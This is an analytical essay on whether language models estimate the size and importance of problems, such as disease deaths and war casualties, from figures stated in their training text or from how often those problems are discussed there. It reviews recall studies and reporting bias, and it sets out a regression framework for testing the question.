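# Learning magnitudes from text and tracking how much they are discussed

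## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on a very large collection of existing text. Some passages in that collection state how large a problem is by giving a death toll, a count of cases or an expert's estimate. The collection also mentions some problems far more often than others. A model could learn a problem's size from the stated figures or from how often the problem is mentioned, and the two can rank problems in opposite orders.

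Suppose disease A kills 500,000 people a year and a body of text mentions it 1,000 times, while disease B kills 5,000 people a year and the same text mentions it 100,000 times. A kills a hundred times as many people but is mentioned a hundredth as often. Suppose also that every mention correctly gives the disease's death toll. What would a reader of that text conclude about how many people each disease kills?

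A careful reader would conclude that A is deadlier after one mention of each, since the other 99,999 mentions of B only repeat the same number. A reader who ignored the numbers and remembered only how much people discussed each one would think B is deadlier. Real readers probably do some of both. It is harder to guess what a language model does, because its training rewards both ways of reading.

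### How a model learns from text

A training corpus is the text a developer assembles to train a model. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Allen Institute for AI published the corpus for its Olmo 3 family of models along with the models themselves. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main training stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, computer code, mathematics and Wikipedia. Commercial developers disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the size of the text as "more than 10 trillion tokens". The sources it lists include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), scientific and government material, users' interactions with OpenAI's products, and text generated by other models.

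A count of mentions on the web can be a poor guide to what a model trained on, because a training corpus differs from the web it comes from. Ettinger and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents, raised the share of science and software pages, and repeated the pages they rated highest up to seven times. If most of B's 100,000 mentions came from one news story that hundreds of sites had reprinted, most of those mentions would be removed before training. A good medical review of A might appear seven times.

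In pretraining, the main stage of training, a model predicts the next token from the text so far, trillions of times. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes how this works. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters (GPT-3, an early example, had 175 billion). It uses these and the preceding text to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

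The usual penalty for a bad prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the words "Every year disease A kills about" are followed by "500,000", treated as a single token. The penalty is 4.6 if the model gives "500,000" a probability of 1%, and 0.7 if it gives 50%. Training adjusts the parameters until "500,000" becomes a likely continuation of those words and similar ones. A model stores a fact in this sense, without anyone writing it into a table inside the model.

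Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, observed this with invented facts, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed many paraphrases of each fact into the training text at controlled rates, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Models scored at about chance on facts that never appeared in training. With more appearances, scores rose roughly logarithmically, steeply at first and then more slowly. The highest count in their main experiments was 1,000 appearances, the same as disease A's. That is mildly encouraging for learning facts about A, though their corpora were far smaller than a commercial one, so 1,000 appearances made up a larger share of the text.

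The same exercise also teaches a model how often things are mentioned. After the words "The patient was suffering from disease", B is about a hundred times as likely to come next as the alternative, so a model that predicts well has to give B roughly that advantage. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) note a tension, because tracking the surface statistics of text helps a model predict words, but knowledge of the world should not depend on those statistics.

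After pretraining, developers train the model further on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. This later training can change how a model responds to a question such as "Which disease matters more?" without adding many mentions of either disease. Many models can also look things up. Ettinger and colleagues trained one line of Olmo 3 models to call outside tools when a user needs information. A model that retrieves a mortality table can read A's death toll there, whatever its parameters contain. But retrieval helps only if the search finds the right document, and a search for "serious diseases" in a body of text like the one above would mostly return pages about B.

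### Five terms

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True magnitude | The actual size of a problem on a named measure | 500,000 deaths a year for A, 5,000 for B |
| Stated figure | A number that a text gives for a magnitude, right or wrong | "A kills half a million people a year", or a mistaken "50,000" |
| Volume of discussion | How many times a body of text mentions a problem, whatever it says about size | 1,000 for A, 100,000 for B |
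| Magnitude estimate | The number a person or model gives when asked how large a problem is | The answer to "How many people does A kill each year?" |
| Importance judgment | A rating or ranking of how much a problem matters or deserves attention | The answer to "Which disease should get more research money?" |

We need to specify the measure because the order of A and B can depend on it. B might cause more years of disability than A even though it kills far fewer people.

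An estimate of A's annual deaths can be judged by how close it is to the true number, but a judgment of A's importance also depends on what the judge values and on what anyone can do about the problem. Someone can know both death tolls exactly and still hold that B deserves more attention, perhaps because B kills children, or because a cure for B is close and a cure for A is not.

### The discussion hypothesis

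The discussion hypothesis is the claim that a model's judgments rise with volume of discussion even when true magnitude stays the same.

Large problems often attract more discussion than small ones, so a model that simply knew the true magnitudes would also tend to rate much-discussed problems higher. The hypothesis is that a model still rates much-discussed problems higher after one accounts for their true magnitudes. This could hold even if the model ranks A above B, since the hundredfold gap in deaths might outweigh the effect of the hundredfold gap in mentions. The strength of that effect would depend on how the model combines the two. A cleaner test would compare B with a third disease that also kills 5,000 people a year but that hardly anyone writes about.

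There is decent evidence that models register how much something is discussed. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo training text. The researchers then asked two Olmo models which entity in each of many pairs was more popular, and ranked the entities from the answers. For the larger model, the ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with the counts, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. When the model instead scored each entity from 0 to 1,000, the correlation was 0.75.

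Two things weaken this as support for the hypothesis. First, Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type from a larger sample, and a gap that wide makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation falls to 0.51 within the most-mentioned group and to 0.31 within the least-mentioned group. Second, and more seriously, they asked about popularity. How often people write about something is fair evidence of how popular it is, so it is reasonable for a model to answer from mention counts. The result doesn't show whether those counts also affect answers about deaths.

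If they do leak, reporting bias determines which way the answers go wrong. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. It arises because writers leave out what readers already know and dwell on what is unusual or interesting. Gordon and Van Durme named it in 2013 in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* and measured it in about a trillion words of web text, where "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million.

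Their figures for transport come close to a real version of A and B. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006 and 83 plane crashes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often (about 604,000 times against 269,000). The comparison is rough because the web text also covers other countries and years, but no plausible correction would close so large a gap. Estimating crashes by counting mentions would therefore give the wrong order, although a reader could learn the correct order from the accident statistics, which are also text.

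Reporting bias in text misleads only a reader who goes by frequency of mention or something close to it. Psychologists have long described such a habit in people, called the availability heuristic, which is judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, considered ease of recall a generally valid clue, because common things are usually easier to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency makes examples memorable.

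In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of names of 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then judged whether the list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Those names were easier to recall because of what the listeners had heard about those people before, not because of repetition within the list. Something similar may happen when people estimate how common different causes of death are. The term applies to a language model only by analogy, because a model has no memories that come to mind with more or less effort. The nearest equivalent is the higher probability that training gives to B's name.

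### The objection in four premises

The objection to the discussion hypothesis is that mentions can carry numbers. A model that has learned the numbers has no need to infer size from the amount of talk, any more than a doctor with a mortality table does. The argument needs four premises:

1. Text states roughly correct figures for the size of problems.
2. A model retains those figures.
3. It uses them when it compares problems.
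4. Its importance judgments follow them.

If all four hold, the model puts A above B, and B's extra mentions make no difference.

There is some early support for the idea that models do more than tally mentions. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects, which are a good test of reporting bias because people tend to mention a colour when it is unusual. The larger models of the time, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, did significantly better than smaller ones and came closer to human judgments. The result concerns colours rather than death tolls, but it counts against the simplest view, that a model reproduces whatever its corpus mentions most.

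Each premise can fail while the other three stand.

The figures may be missing from the text. In the example, every mention of A gives the death toll, but an actual article about a patient or a new drug may not give the number of people the disease kills, and for some problems nobody has a good count. Corpus cleaning can make this worse. When Ettinger and colleagues prepared their academic PDFs, they discarded documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. A filter like that will tend to remove statistical annexes, the natural place to look for deaths by cause.

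The text may also state the figure without the model retaining it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in the corpus strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, so a model may fail to recall A's figure if few mentions of A include it. In *LMEnt* (2025), however, a model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training in ways that frequency alone did not explain. Language also matters. When Gaber and colleagues trained a small model on English and Arabic, seeing a fact in one language helped it answer questions in the other only about 1% as much as seeing the fact in the language of the question. In a larger model, it helped about 6% as much. If A mostly kills people in countries whose doctors and journalists write in other languages, its 1,000 mentions could do very little to help a model answer questions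 about it in English.

A model may also retain the figure but not use it. It might answer "500,000" when asked for A's death toll but name B when asked for the world's most serious diseases, because that question doesn't call for a number and B is the more likely word. Kauf and colleagues found a related weakness in five models released between 2018 and 2023. When two sentences meant nearly the same thing, people rated them as almost equally plausible (a correlation of 0.90 across pairs). The best model's scores had a correlation of only 0.56, partly because they also depended on how common the individual words were. Those models are old and small by current standards, so the numbers are weak evidence about a 2026 system, but they do show that a model's knowledge can affect its output more under one wording than another.

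Finally, a model may compare the death tolls correctly and still rate B as more important. The rating alone doesn't show whether the model has a good reason, such as B's effect on children, or absorbed the rating from a corpus in which writers call B urgent a hundred times as often as they call A urgent.

A model that recites the correct death toll for A has therefore passed only part of the test, because it may still not use that figure to compare events or judge their importance. A model that cannot recall the death toll will have to guess, and it may guess badly for reasons unrelated to how much people write about A. Errors support the discussion hypothesis only if the model tends to overestimate events that are mentioned more relative to those mentioned less.

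## Which magnitudes text states and which a model retains

A model can learn that disease A kills 500,000 people a year only if somebody counted or estimated the deaths and wrote the number down. The model then has to retain that number through training on trillions of other tokens. Both steps succeed for some problems, but they tend to fail more often for the problems that people write about least. The objection to the discussion hypothesis assumes that both usually succeed.

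### Where the figures come from

The best figures for deaths come from registration. A doctor certifies the cause of each death, a registry records it, and a statistical office publishes the totals. Where this system works, writers can quote a nearly complete count. But many poorer countries register only some of their deaths, and some certificates give a vague or mistaken cause.

The Global Burden of Disease study fills those gaps with statistical models. Its researchers combine death registers, surveys, and interviews in which relatives describe the symptoms of someone who died. Where a country has little data, the models draw on data from similar countries, so the study has figures even for places where nobody counted. Journalists quoting these figures often leave out the margin of error, so an estimate may appear in a language model's training text in the same form as a count.

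For some problems, such as the risk of a nuclear war, there is nothing to count yet and the only figures are experts' judgments. Deaths in wars that have happened can be counted, but often only in part. Fighting disrupts the registration of deaths, so researchers rely heavily on news reports and the records of humanitarian organisations, and they can't count deaths that nobody reported.

### How far a war count falls short

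The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) is one of the most widely used databases of this kind. Its staff read reports of each violent event and record low, best and high estimates of the deaths. They are deliberately cautious, so when a news report mentions "many" deaths without giving a number, they enter 3, and for "dozens" they enter 24.

Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024), in *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars*, tried to estimate how far these records fall below the true tolls. They used expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. After a workshop with 15 UCDP coders, 13 coders filled in a questionnaire in May and June 2023. For each of several recorded death tolls between 0 and 100,000, they rated how likely the true toll was to lie in various ranges. For an event recorded at 13 deaths, one coder's answers gave a 64% probability that the true toll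 was exactly 13, 12% that it was between 4 and 12, and 19% that it was between 14 and 24.

The researchers then looked for a curve that matched the coders' answers. The best fit combined a spike at the recorded number with a spread of other values that extended further above it than below. With this curve they could estimate a range of plausible tolls for any number in the database, including numbers they had not asked the coders about.

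According to the fitted curves, the average plausible toll is about double the recorded toll for an event with one recorded death, and about 30% above it for an event with 100. The two are equal at about 23,000 deaths, and beyond that the coders think the recorded tolls are slightly too high on average.

For the fighting in Syria between 2020 and 2022, the researchers drew a plausible toll for each recorded event that involved the government, added up the tolls, and repeated this 1,000 times. Their best estimate was almost 60% higher than the recorded count. For Ethiopia in the same years, their best estimate was close to the recorded count, but there was about a 10% chance that the count was at least 10,000 too low and a similar chance that it was at least 10,000 too high.

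Syria's gap is larger than Ethiopia's because the Syrian total is made up of many small events, for which the proportional shortfall is greatest, whereas a single event accounts for 75,340 of the Ethiopian deaths. Poor information does not explain the difference, since Vesco and colleagues chose Syria as their example of good information and Ethiopia as their example of bad.

Some of the pattern is arithmetic. A recorded toll of one death can be too high by at most one, but it can be too low by any number, and if one death was missed, the true toll is twice the recorded one. Missing one death out of 1,000 hardly changes the total. The coding rules also lower the counts, because coders record "many" as 3 and often know of more deaths than they can document to the database's standard. Reporters also pay less attention to small incidents. Sloboda and colleagues (2013), in a comparison of sources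 on Iraq that the Uppsala team reviews, found that journalists under-reported low-intensity violence.

The 60% figure reflects what 13 coders believe about a database they helped build, and nobody checked it against a fuller count of the Syrian dead. The coders know the sources well, but they could all be wrong in the same way. The estimate also leaves out events that never reached the database, and there could be many of them. Weidmann (2016), another study in the same review, found that international news covered only 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents started in Afghanistan in 2008.

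Estimates can differ widely where records are even worse. Vesco and colleagues cite figures for excess deaths in Cambodia in the 1970s that range from 75,000 to 2.2 million. A model's training text about Cambodia could therefore contain figures that differ almost thirtyfold, and the model would need a way to choose between them.

### Attention affects the count

Many of the conditions that make a death more likely to be counted also make it more likely to be written about. In the studies that Vesco and colleagues review, UCDP records were less precise for events further from internet access, and killings of political figures in Afghanistan were more likely to be reported than killings of unknown citizens. Press freedom also affects both counting and coverage. The amount of text about deaths and the figures it states are therefore not fully independent, even before a model processes the text.

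Suppose two wars each kill 10,000 people. Reporters can reach most of the first war, where they document 9,000 deaths, but only half of the second, where they document 5,000. Someone who ignores the number of articles and uses only the figures in them will conclude that the first war killed almost twice as many people.

A model that did the same would fit the discussion hypothesis, but only by learning the numbers and ignoring how much they are discussed, as recommended in the objection. The first premise would be at fault. Checking the model's answers against the database wouldn't reveal the error either, because the database has the same gap.

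This matters most when comparing problems of similar size. An undercount like the one estimated for Syria could easily reverse the order of two wars, but it is far too small to reverse the order of diseases A and B, which differ a hundredfold. Not every study finds that attention follows violence in a simple way. Urlacher (2009), for example, found no strong relationship between news coverage and trends in civil war. The undercount can shrink when investigators other than journalists, such as human rights groups, collect their own reports.

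### One airstrike in two languages

The figures people publish can also depend on which side they are on. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, tested whether such differences carry over to a model's answers. They repeatedly asked GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT then used, how many people individual airstrikes from the UCDP database had killed. They asked about Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic, and about Turkish strikes in Turkish and Kurdish. Swissinfo reports that the Hebrew and Arabic questions covered 50 randomly chosen strikes, including one on the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza in August 2014.

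The model's estimates were 34% lower (plus or minus 11%) in the attacker's language than in the targeted group's. Its answers in the attacker's language were also more likely to deny that the strike had happened or to describe an attack by the other side. A simpler test of GPT-4 showed the same trends.

The attacker's language has more speakers than the target's in one conflict and fewer in the other. Turkish has 90 to 100 million speakers, against 15 to 20 million for the Kurdish dialect in the study, while Hebrew has about 9 million, against roughly 380 million for Arabic. The gap ran in the same direction in both conflicts, so the total amount of text in a language is unlikely to explain it.

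The remaining explanation is the content of the text. Arabic writers probably discuss deaths in Gaza more than Hebrew writers do, and they may also give higher figures. Steinert and Kazenwadel point out that each side in a war has reasons to raise the figures for its own victims and lower those for its enemy's. The volume of discussion and the stated figures could therefore shift the estimates in the same direction, and comparing languages can't separate the two effects. The comparison also covers only one kind of attack in two conflicts and uses models that are now old. It does show that the "stated figure" for an event can depend on the language of the question.

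### How frequency affects recall

Even when the text contains a good figure, a model may not retain it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) found that models answer questions better when more training documents mention the people or things involved. More recent experiments measure this effect and find some limits to it.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some of the topics had millions of published works and others had fewer than 50. An automated system checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against public catalogues, and gave it a score from 0 (invented or badly wrong) to 1 (correct). For 16 of the models, of known size and similar design, the researchers fitted this formula:

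$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

*P* is the number of parameters in the model and *S* is the number of published works on the topic. σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the Greek letters inside the brackets are constants fitted to the data. Model size and topic size together explained 60% of the variation in quality across the 16 models, and between 74% and 94% within single model families.

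The logarithms mean that each tenfold increase in *S* adds the same amount inside the brackets. In the middle of the curve, quality rose by about 0.08 with ten times as many works on a topic, and by about 0.22 with ten times as many parameters in the Llama family. So it took a roughly thousandfold larger literature to match the benefit of a tenfold larger model. The curve flattens near the top, so topic size should matter less for a model that already recalls most references correctly.

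Smith and colleagues suggest that a model has to store far more facts than it has separate places to put them, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. On this account, repeating a fact strengthens its signal, and a larger model has less noise from interference. The data fit this explanation but could also fit others, because the models chose which references to list and a large field offers many famous papers to choose from. Someone with an ordinary memory could also name ten real papers on climate change more easily than ten on biometric voter registration. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a particular fact, such as A's death toll, because a model can't swap that fact for an easier one.

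*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested particular facts and counted mentions in the training text itself. The researchers indexed Dolma, an 11-terabyte open corpus built for the Olmo models, and asked an Olmo model yes-or-no questions about true facts, such as whether one place borders another. In each pair of places, at least one name appeared 100,000 times or more. The model confirmed about 15% of the borders when the other name appeared fewer than 1,000 times, 41% when it appeared 1,000 to 10,000 times, 51% when it appeared 10,000 to 100,000 times, and 67% when it also appeared more than 100,000 times.

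Marriages showed no such steady rise. The model confirmed 71% of them when the second spouse's name was rare and 67% when both names were common. The order of the names mattered more, since the model confirmed only 45% of marriages between a rare and a common name when the question began with the rare one. With two common names, order made no significant difference. If death tolls behave the same way, a question that starts with a rarely mentioned disease will be hard even for a model that could connect the disease and the number in another context. However, the percentages count "yes" answers to true statements, so a model that said yes more readily after a familiar name would also have produced part of this pattern.

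A model may fail to recall a fact that its parameters contain. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests whether a model has encoded a fact, and then whether it can recall the fact directly, without reasoning first. Encoding differed by only about 5 percentage points between the most popular fifth of facts and the least popular fifth, while recall differed far more. The second premise may therefore hold for a large recent model in the narrow sense that A's death toll is somewhere in its parameters, even if the model fails to recall it when asked an ordinary question.

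Popularity doesn't always matter even for recall. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked three models to list all the facts they could about 600 subjects from Wikipedia. It sorted the subjects by how many statements each had in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measured what share of the facts in a reference collection each model produced.

| Wikidata statements about the subject | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
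|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34% | 35% | 9% |
| 20 to 49 | 34% | 37% | 9% |
| 50 or more | 47% | 47% | 9% |

Llama 4 Scout produced very little about any subject, so popularity could make little difference. For the other two models, the benefit of popularity came almost entirely from the top group, the most popular 5% of subjects. That benefit is hard to interpret because the instructions told the models that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more and obscure ones as few as 5 or 10. A model that followed the instructions would list more about famous subjects regardless of what it knew. GPT-5.4 was also slightly less accurate about famous subjects. The reference documents supported 69% of its statements about the least popular group and 62% of those about the most popular group.

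A Wikidata count is also only a rough guide to how often a subject appeared in training. *LMEnt*, which used more careful counts of mentions, suggests that other factors also affect whether a model learns a fact, including when the fact first appears in training and whether the text uses the subject's full name. Frequency helps models recall facts, but the effect is strongest for small models and very rare subjects, and much less certain when a large model is asked about a moderately well-known subject. Most major causes of death are not very rare subjects, which supports the objection.

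### Repetition and variety

A count of mentions also doesn't distinguish a thousand copies of one sentence from a thousand separate explanations. In an earlier series of papers, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could use a fact more flexibly after training on different wordings of it. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition and variety directly, using invented facts that no model could already know.

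One such fact was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models on each fact, either by repeating the same statement in two fixed formats or by using 24 varied examples that reworded the fact, asked questions about it and drew out a consequence. They then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict marking required the right conclusion (in this case, that it would melt), while lenient marking also accepted a correct statement of the melting rule that left the question unanswered.

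After training on a repeated statement, the models' lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than their strict ones. The models could often recite the fact but not use it. After training on varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. Training for eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently help the models apply the fact.

This is a problem for the objection, because death tolls often spread when an agency publishes a number and hundreds of articles copy the same sentence. A model might learn to complete "Every year disease A kills about" without learning to use the number when someone asks whether A or B kills more people. By this measure, a few hundred mentions of A in different contexts could count for more than many thousands of reprinted mentions of B.

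Variety had a second, stranger effect. When the researchers taught a model twenty facts in a row, it answered 46% of questions about the first nineteen correctly if every fact came with varied examples, and 1% if every fact came as a repeated statement. It would be natural to conclude that varied examples make a fact more durable. To check, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others, and changed the method for the first fact and the later ones separately. These were the scores on the first fact at the end:

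| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How well the model remembered the first fact depended on how it learned everything afterwards, with no clear effect from how it learned the fact itself. In this setting, repeating a sentence about a later fact many times could damage the model's memory of the first.

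It is doubtful how far this carries over to pretraining, which mixes its material instead of repeating one sentence at a time. Developers also remove many duplicates. Repeating one sentence changed the model's parameters more than the varied examples did, and this larger change may account for some of the forgetting. The results on using a fact seem safer to generalise than those on retaining it, because they agree with the earlier work.

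### A less accurate estimate is not a smaller one

A model's estimates of death tolls are therefore likely to be more accurate for much-discussed problems than for neglected ones. That alone doesn't support the discussion hypothesis, because an estimate can become more accurate without becoming larger.

Suppose A's death toll is 500,000 but appears too rarely in a model's training text for the model to retain it, and the model's estimates are as likely to be 50,000 as 5 million. These estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, but they are too low as often as too high. B's toll appears often, and the model's estimates of it all fall between 4,500 and 5,500. The extra mentions of B's toll have made the estimates far more precise without making them larger.

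We can write this as

$$\log \hat{M} = \log M + e$$

where *M* is the true magnitude, *M̂* is the model's estimate and *e* is the error. If frequency only helps a model remember, then more mentions reduce the spread of *e* and leave its average at zero. The discussion hypothesis needs the average of *e* to rise with mentions. Experiments that mark answers as right or wrong, as most of the recall experiments above do, can't distinguish the two.

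Using the logarithm matters here because the plain average of 50,000 and 5 million is about 2.5 million, five times A's true toll. A researcher who averaged the raw guesses would conclude that the model overestimates the neglected disease, when its estimates are only uncertain.

The average error need not be zero. It depends on what a model does when it can't recall the right number. It might fall back on a number typical of diseases in general, which would pull large tolls down and small ones up. It might also give a number that belongs to something else. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model facts by repetition, and for the facts it could no longer use, about 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later.

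Steinert and Kazenwadel suspect that something similar happened with the airstrikes. GPT-3.5 gave significantly higher death tolls than Arabic news reports from the days after each strike, whether they asked in Arabic or in Hebrew. They suggest that the model could not match a strike to its own toll, and instead gave a number from a more famous attack or a running total for the whole conflict. Attacks become famous partly because they kill many people, so these numbers tend to be too high.

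If that is right, obscurity made the estimates larger, whereas under the discussion hypothesis it would make them smaller. But borrowing can also make estimates too small. A model that confused disease A with the much-discussed disease B would give 5,000 deaths instead of the true 500,000.

Some models give no number, as GPT-3.5 did when it denied that a strike had taken place. A researcher who drops those answers from the average will see no effect on the size of the estimates. But when someone asks a model to list the world's deadliest diseases, leaving disease A off the list has much the same effect as estimating its death toll at zero.

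## What the discussion hypothesis predicts

The discussion hypothesis is hard to test while it is stated only in words. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) describes an availability heuristic in language models, a tendency to draw heavily on whatever the training data repeats often. In the paper's example, GPT-3 used feminine pronouns for a nurse and masculine ones for a plastic surgeon when the prompt did not give either person's gender.

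This description would also fit a model that gets death tolls right. If a corpus gives disease A's toll 1,000 times, the toll is also something the training data repeats, and a model that draws on it will put A above B. A useful test needs to measure the effects of the figures and the mentions separately.

### The hypothesis as an equation

One way to do this is to write

$$\log J = a + b \log M + c \log F$$

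*J* is the model's judgment, *M* is the true magnitude and *F* is the volume of discussion. The logarithms are to base 10. Given *J*, *M* and *F* for many problems, regression finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that fit the data best. The constant *b* measures how strongly judgments respond to true magnitude among problems with the same number of mentions, and *c*, which the discussion hypothesis is about, measures how strongly they respond to mentions among problems of the same true magnitude.

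Because of the logarithms, *b* and *c* act as exponents. A problem with 100 times as many mentions gets a judgment 10 times as high if *c* is 0.5, and about 1.6 times as high if *c* is 0.1.

These are the estimates that three imaginary readers would give for diseases A and B:

| Reader | *a* | *b* | *c* | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes only by the figures | 0 | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | 5,000 |
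| Goes only by mentions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Gives both equal weight | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22,400 | 22,400 |

The reader who gives deaths and mentions equal weight in effect multiplies them and takes the square root. The product is 500 million for both diseases, so this reader judges them equally deadly, although A kills 100 times as many people. The estimate is too low by a factor of about 22 for A and too high by a factor of about 4.5 for B. A different value of *a* would raise or lower both estimates together and leave them equal.

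The equation also works for importance judgments, but no value of *b* is correct for them, because people can reasonably disagree about how much deaths should count. An estimate of deaths, however, is correct when it equals *M*, which requires *b* to be 1 and *a* and *c* to be 0.

### Weak, strong and extreme versions

On the weak version of the hypothesis, *c* is above 0, so mentions have some effect. On the strong version, *c* is larger than *b*, so a given ratio in mentions has more effect than the same ratio in deaths. On the extreme version, *b* is 0, so true magnitude has no effect.

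A model puts A above B if

$$b \log \frac{M_A}{M_B} > c \log \frac{F_B}{F_A}$$

Both ratios are 100 in the example, so the model ranks the diseases wrongly only if *c* is larger than *b*. Someone who expects a mistake about A and B must therefore believe the strong version.

The weak version can still produce mistakes when the gap in mentions is much wider than the gap in deaths. Suppose *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.2. One disease kills 20,000 people a year, and another kills 10,000 but gets 100 times as many mentions. The extra mentions multiply the second disease's estimate by about 2.5 relative to the first, which outweighs the twofold difference in deaths and reverses the order. A model like this would rank hazards reliably only when they differ greatly in size.

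If all four premises of the objection from stated figures held without exception, *b* would be 1 and *c* would be 0 for estimates, and every version of the discussion hypothesis would be false. But the usual evidence for the objection, that models can recall many facts and sometimes overcome reporting bias, shows only that *b* is above 0. That refutes the extreme version, which few people are likely to hold.

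A model with *b* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.1 would put A at about 269,000 deaths and B at about 6,700. It would rank them correctly, and anyone who checked would rightly conclude that it had learned from the figures, but the weak version would still be true of it. A critic has to show that *b* is at least as large as *c* to refute the strong version, and that *c* is zero or negligible to refute the weak one.

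Supporters of the hypothesis must likewise show that *c* is large enough to matter. A large enough study could detect a *c* of 0.02, but at that value a hundredfold gap in mentions raises an estimate by only about 10%. That result would support the weak version of the hypothesis but would not be a reason to distrust the model's answers.

### Why a correlation with mentions is not enough

A correlation between a model's judgments and mentions would be much simpler to test for, but it would not show that the model relies on mentions. Large problems often attract more discussion, so *M* and *F* tend to rise together. The reader who goes only by the figures gives estimates equal to *M*. If the logarithms of *M* and *F* have a correlation of 0.7, then the logarithms of this reader's estimates and of *F* also have a correlation of 0.7, even though the reader ignores mentions.

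A regression that leaves out *M* has the same fault. It gives a slope for mentions of

$$c + bs$$

where *s* is the amount by which log *M* rises, on average, for each unit of log *F*. With *s* at 0.5, the reader who goes only by the figures would appear to have a *c* of 0.5.

Including *M* in the regression solves this in principle, because the regression then compares problems of similar size that get different amounts of discussion, but the data must include enough such problems. If log *M* and log *F* have a correlation of 0.9, the margin of error on *c* is about 2.3 times as wide as it would be if they were uncorrelated. Pairs like A and B, where the deadlier disease gets fewer mentions, are especially informative.

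A less obvious problem is that researchers often can't measure *M* accurately. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, but ice cream had no effect on the deaths. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49, which vanished, as it should, when the researchers controlled for the recorded temperature. They then controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of the variation in the ratings came from real differences. A statistically significant correlation of 0.33 remained. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, controlling for the ratings failed to remove the false effect 92% of the time.

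Death tolls play the part of temperature here. Suppose a model's estimates are exactly right, but the researcher's own figures for *M* contain random errors. If log *M* and log *F* vary by similar amounts, have a correlation of *r*, and the researcher's figures have a reliability of *λ*, the regression will on average give

$$c = \frac{r(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda r^2}$$

With *r* at 0.7 and *λ* at 0.8, the coefficient on mentions is 0.23, and *b* falls from 1 to 0.67. A hundredfold gap in mentions would appear to almost triple a model's estimates, even though it has no effect on them. Mentions get a positive coefficient because they contain information about the true toll that the researcher's faulty figures lack.

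Collecting more data makes the false result more likely, because a larger sample can detect a smaller coefficient, whether or not it reflects a real effect. In one set of calculations by Westfall and Yarkoni, with 30,000 observations and modest correlations, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gave them 25% of the time at a reliability of 0.8, and 76% of the time at 0.4. They recommend structural equation modelling, a family of methods that include measurement error in the analysis but rely on assumptions of their own.

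Errors in *F* have the opposite effect, making *c* look smaller than it is. They are likely because researchers often have to count mentions on the public web, which can differ a lot from the model's training corpus. With the same reliability and correlation as above, a model whose estimates depended only on mentions would appear to have a *b* of 0.23, as if it had learned from the figures.

The error in *M* may not be random either. In the earlier example of two equally deadly wars, reporters documented more of the deaths in the war they could reach. A model that repeats the stated figures will appear to have a positive *c* if the researcher controls for the true tolls, because the better-covered war gets the higher estimate, but its *c* will be zero if the researcher controls for the stated figures. Controlling for the stated figures is therefore the better way to test whether mentions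 affect a model apart from the numbers.

### Shrinkage

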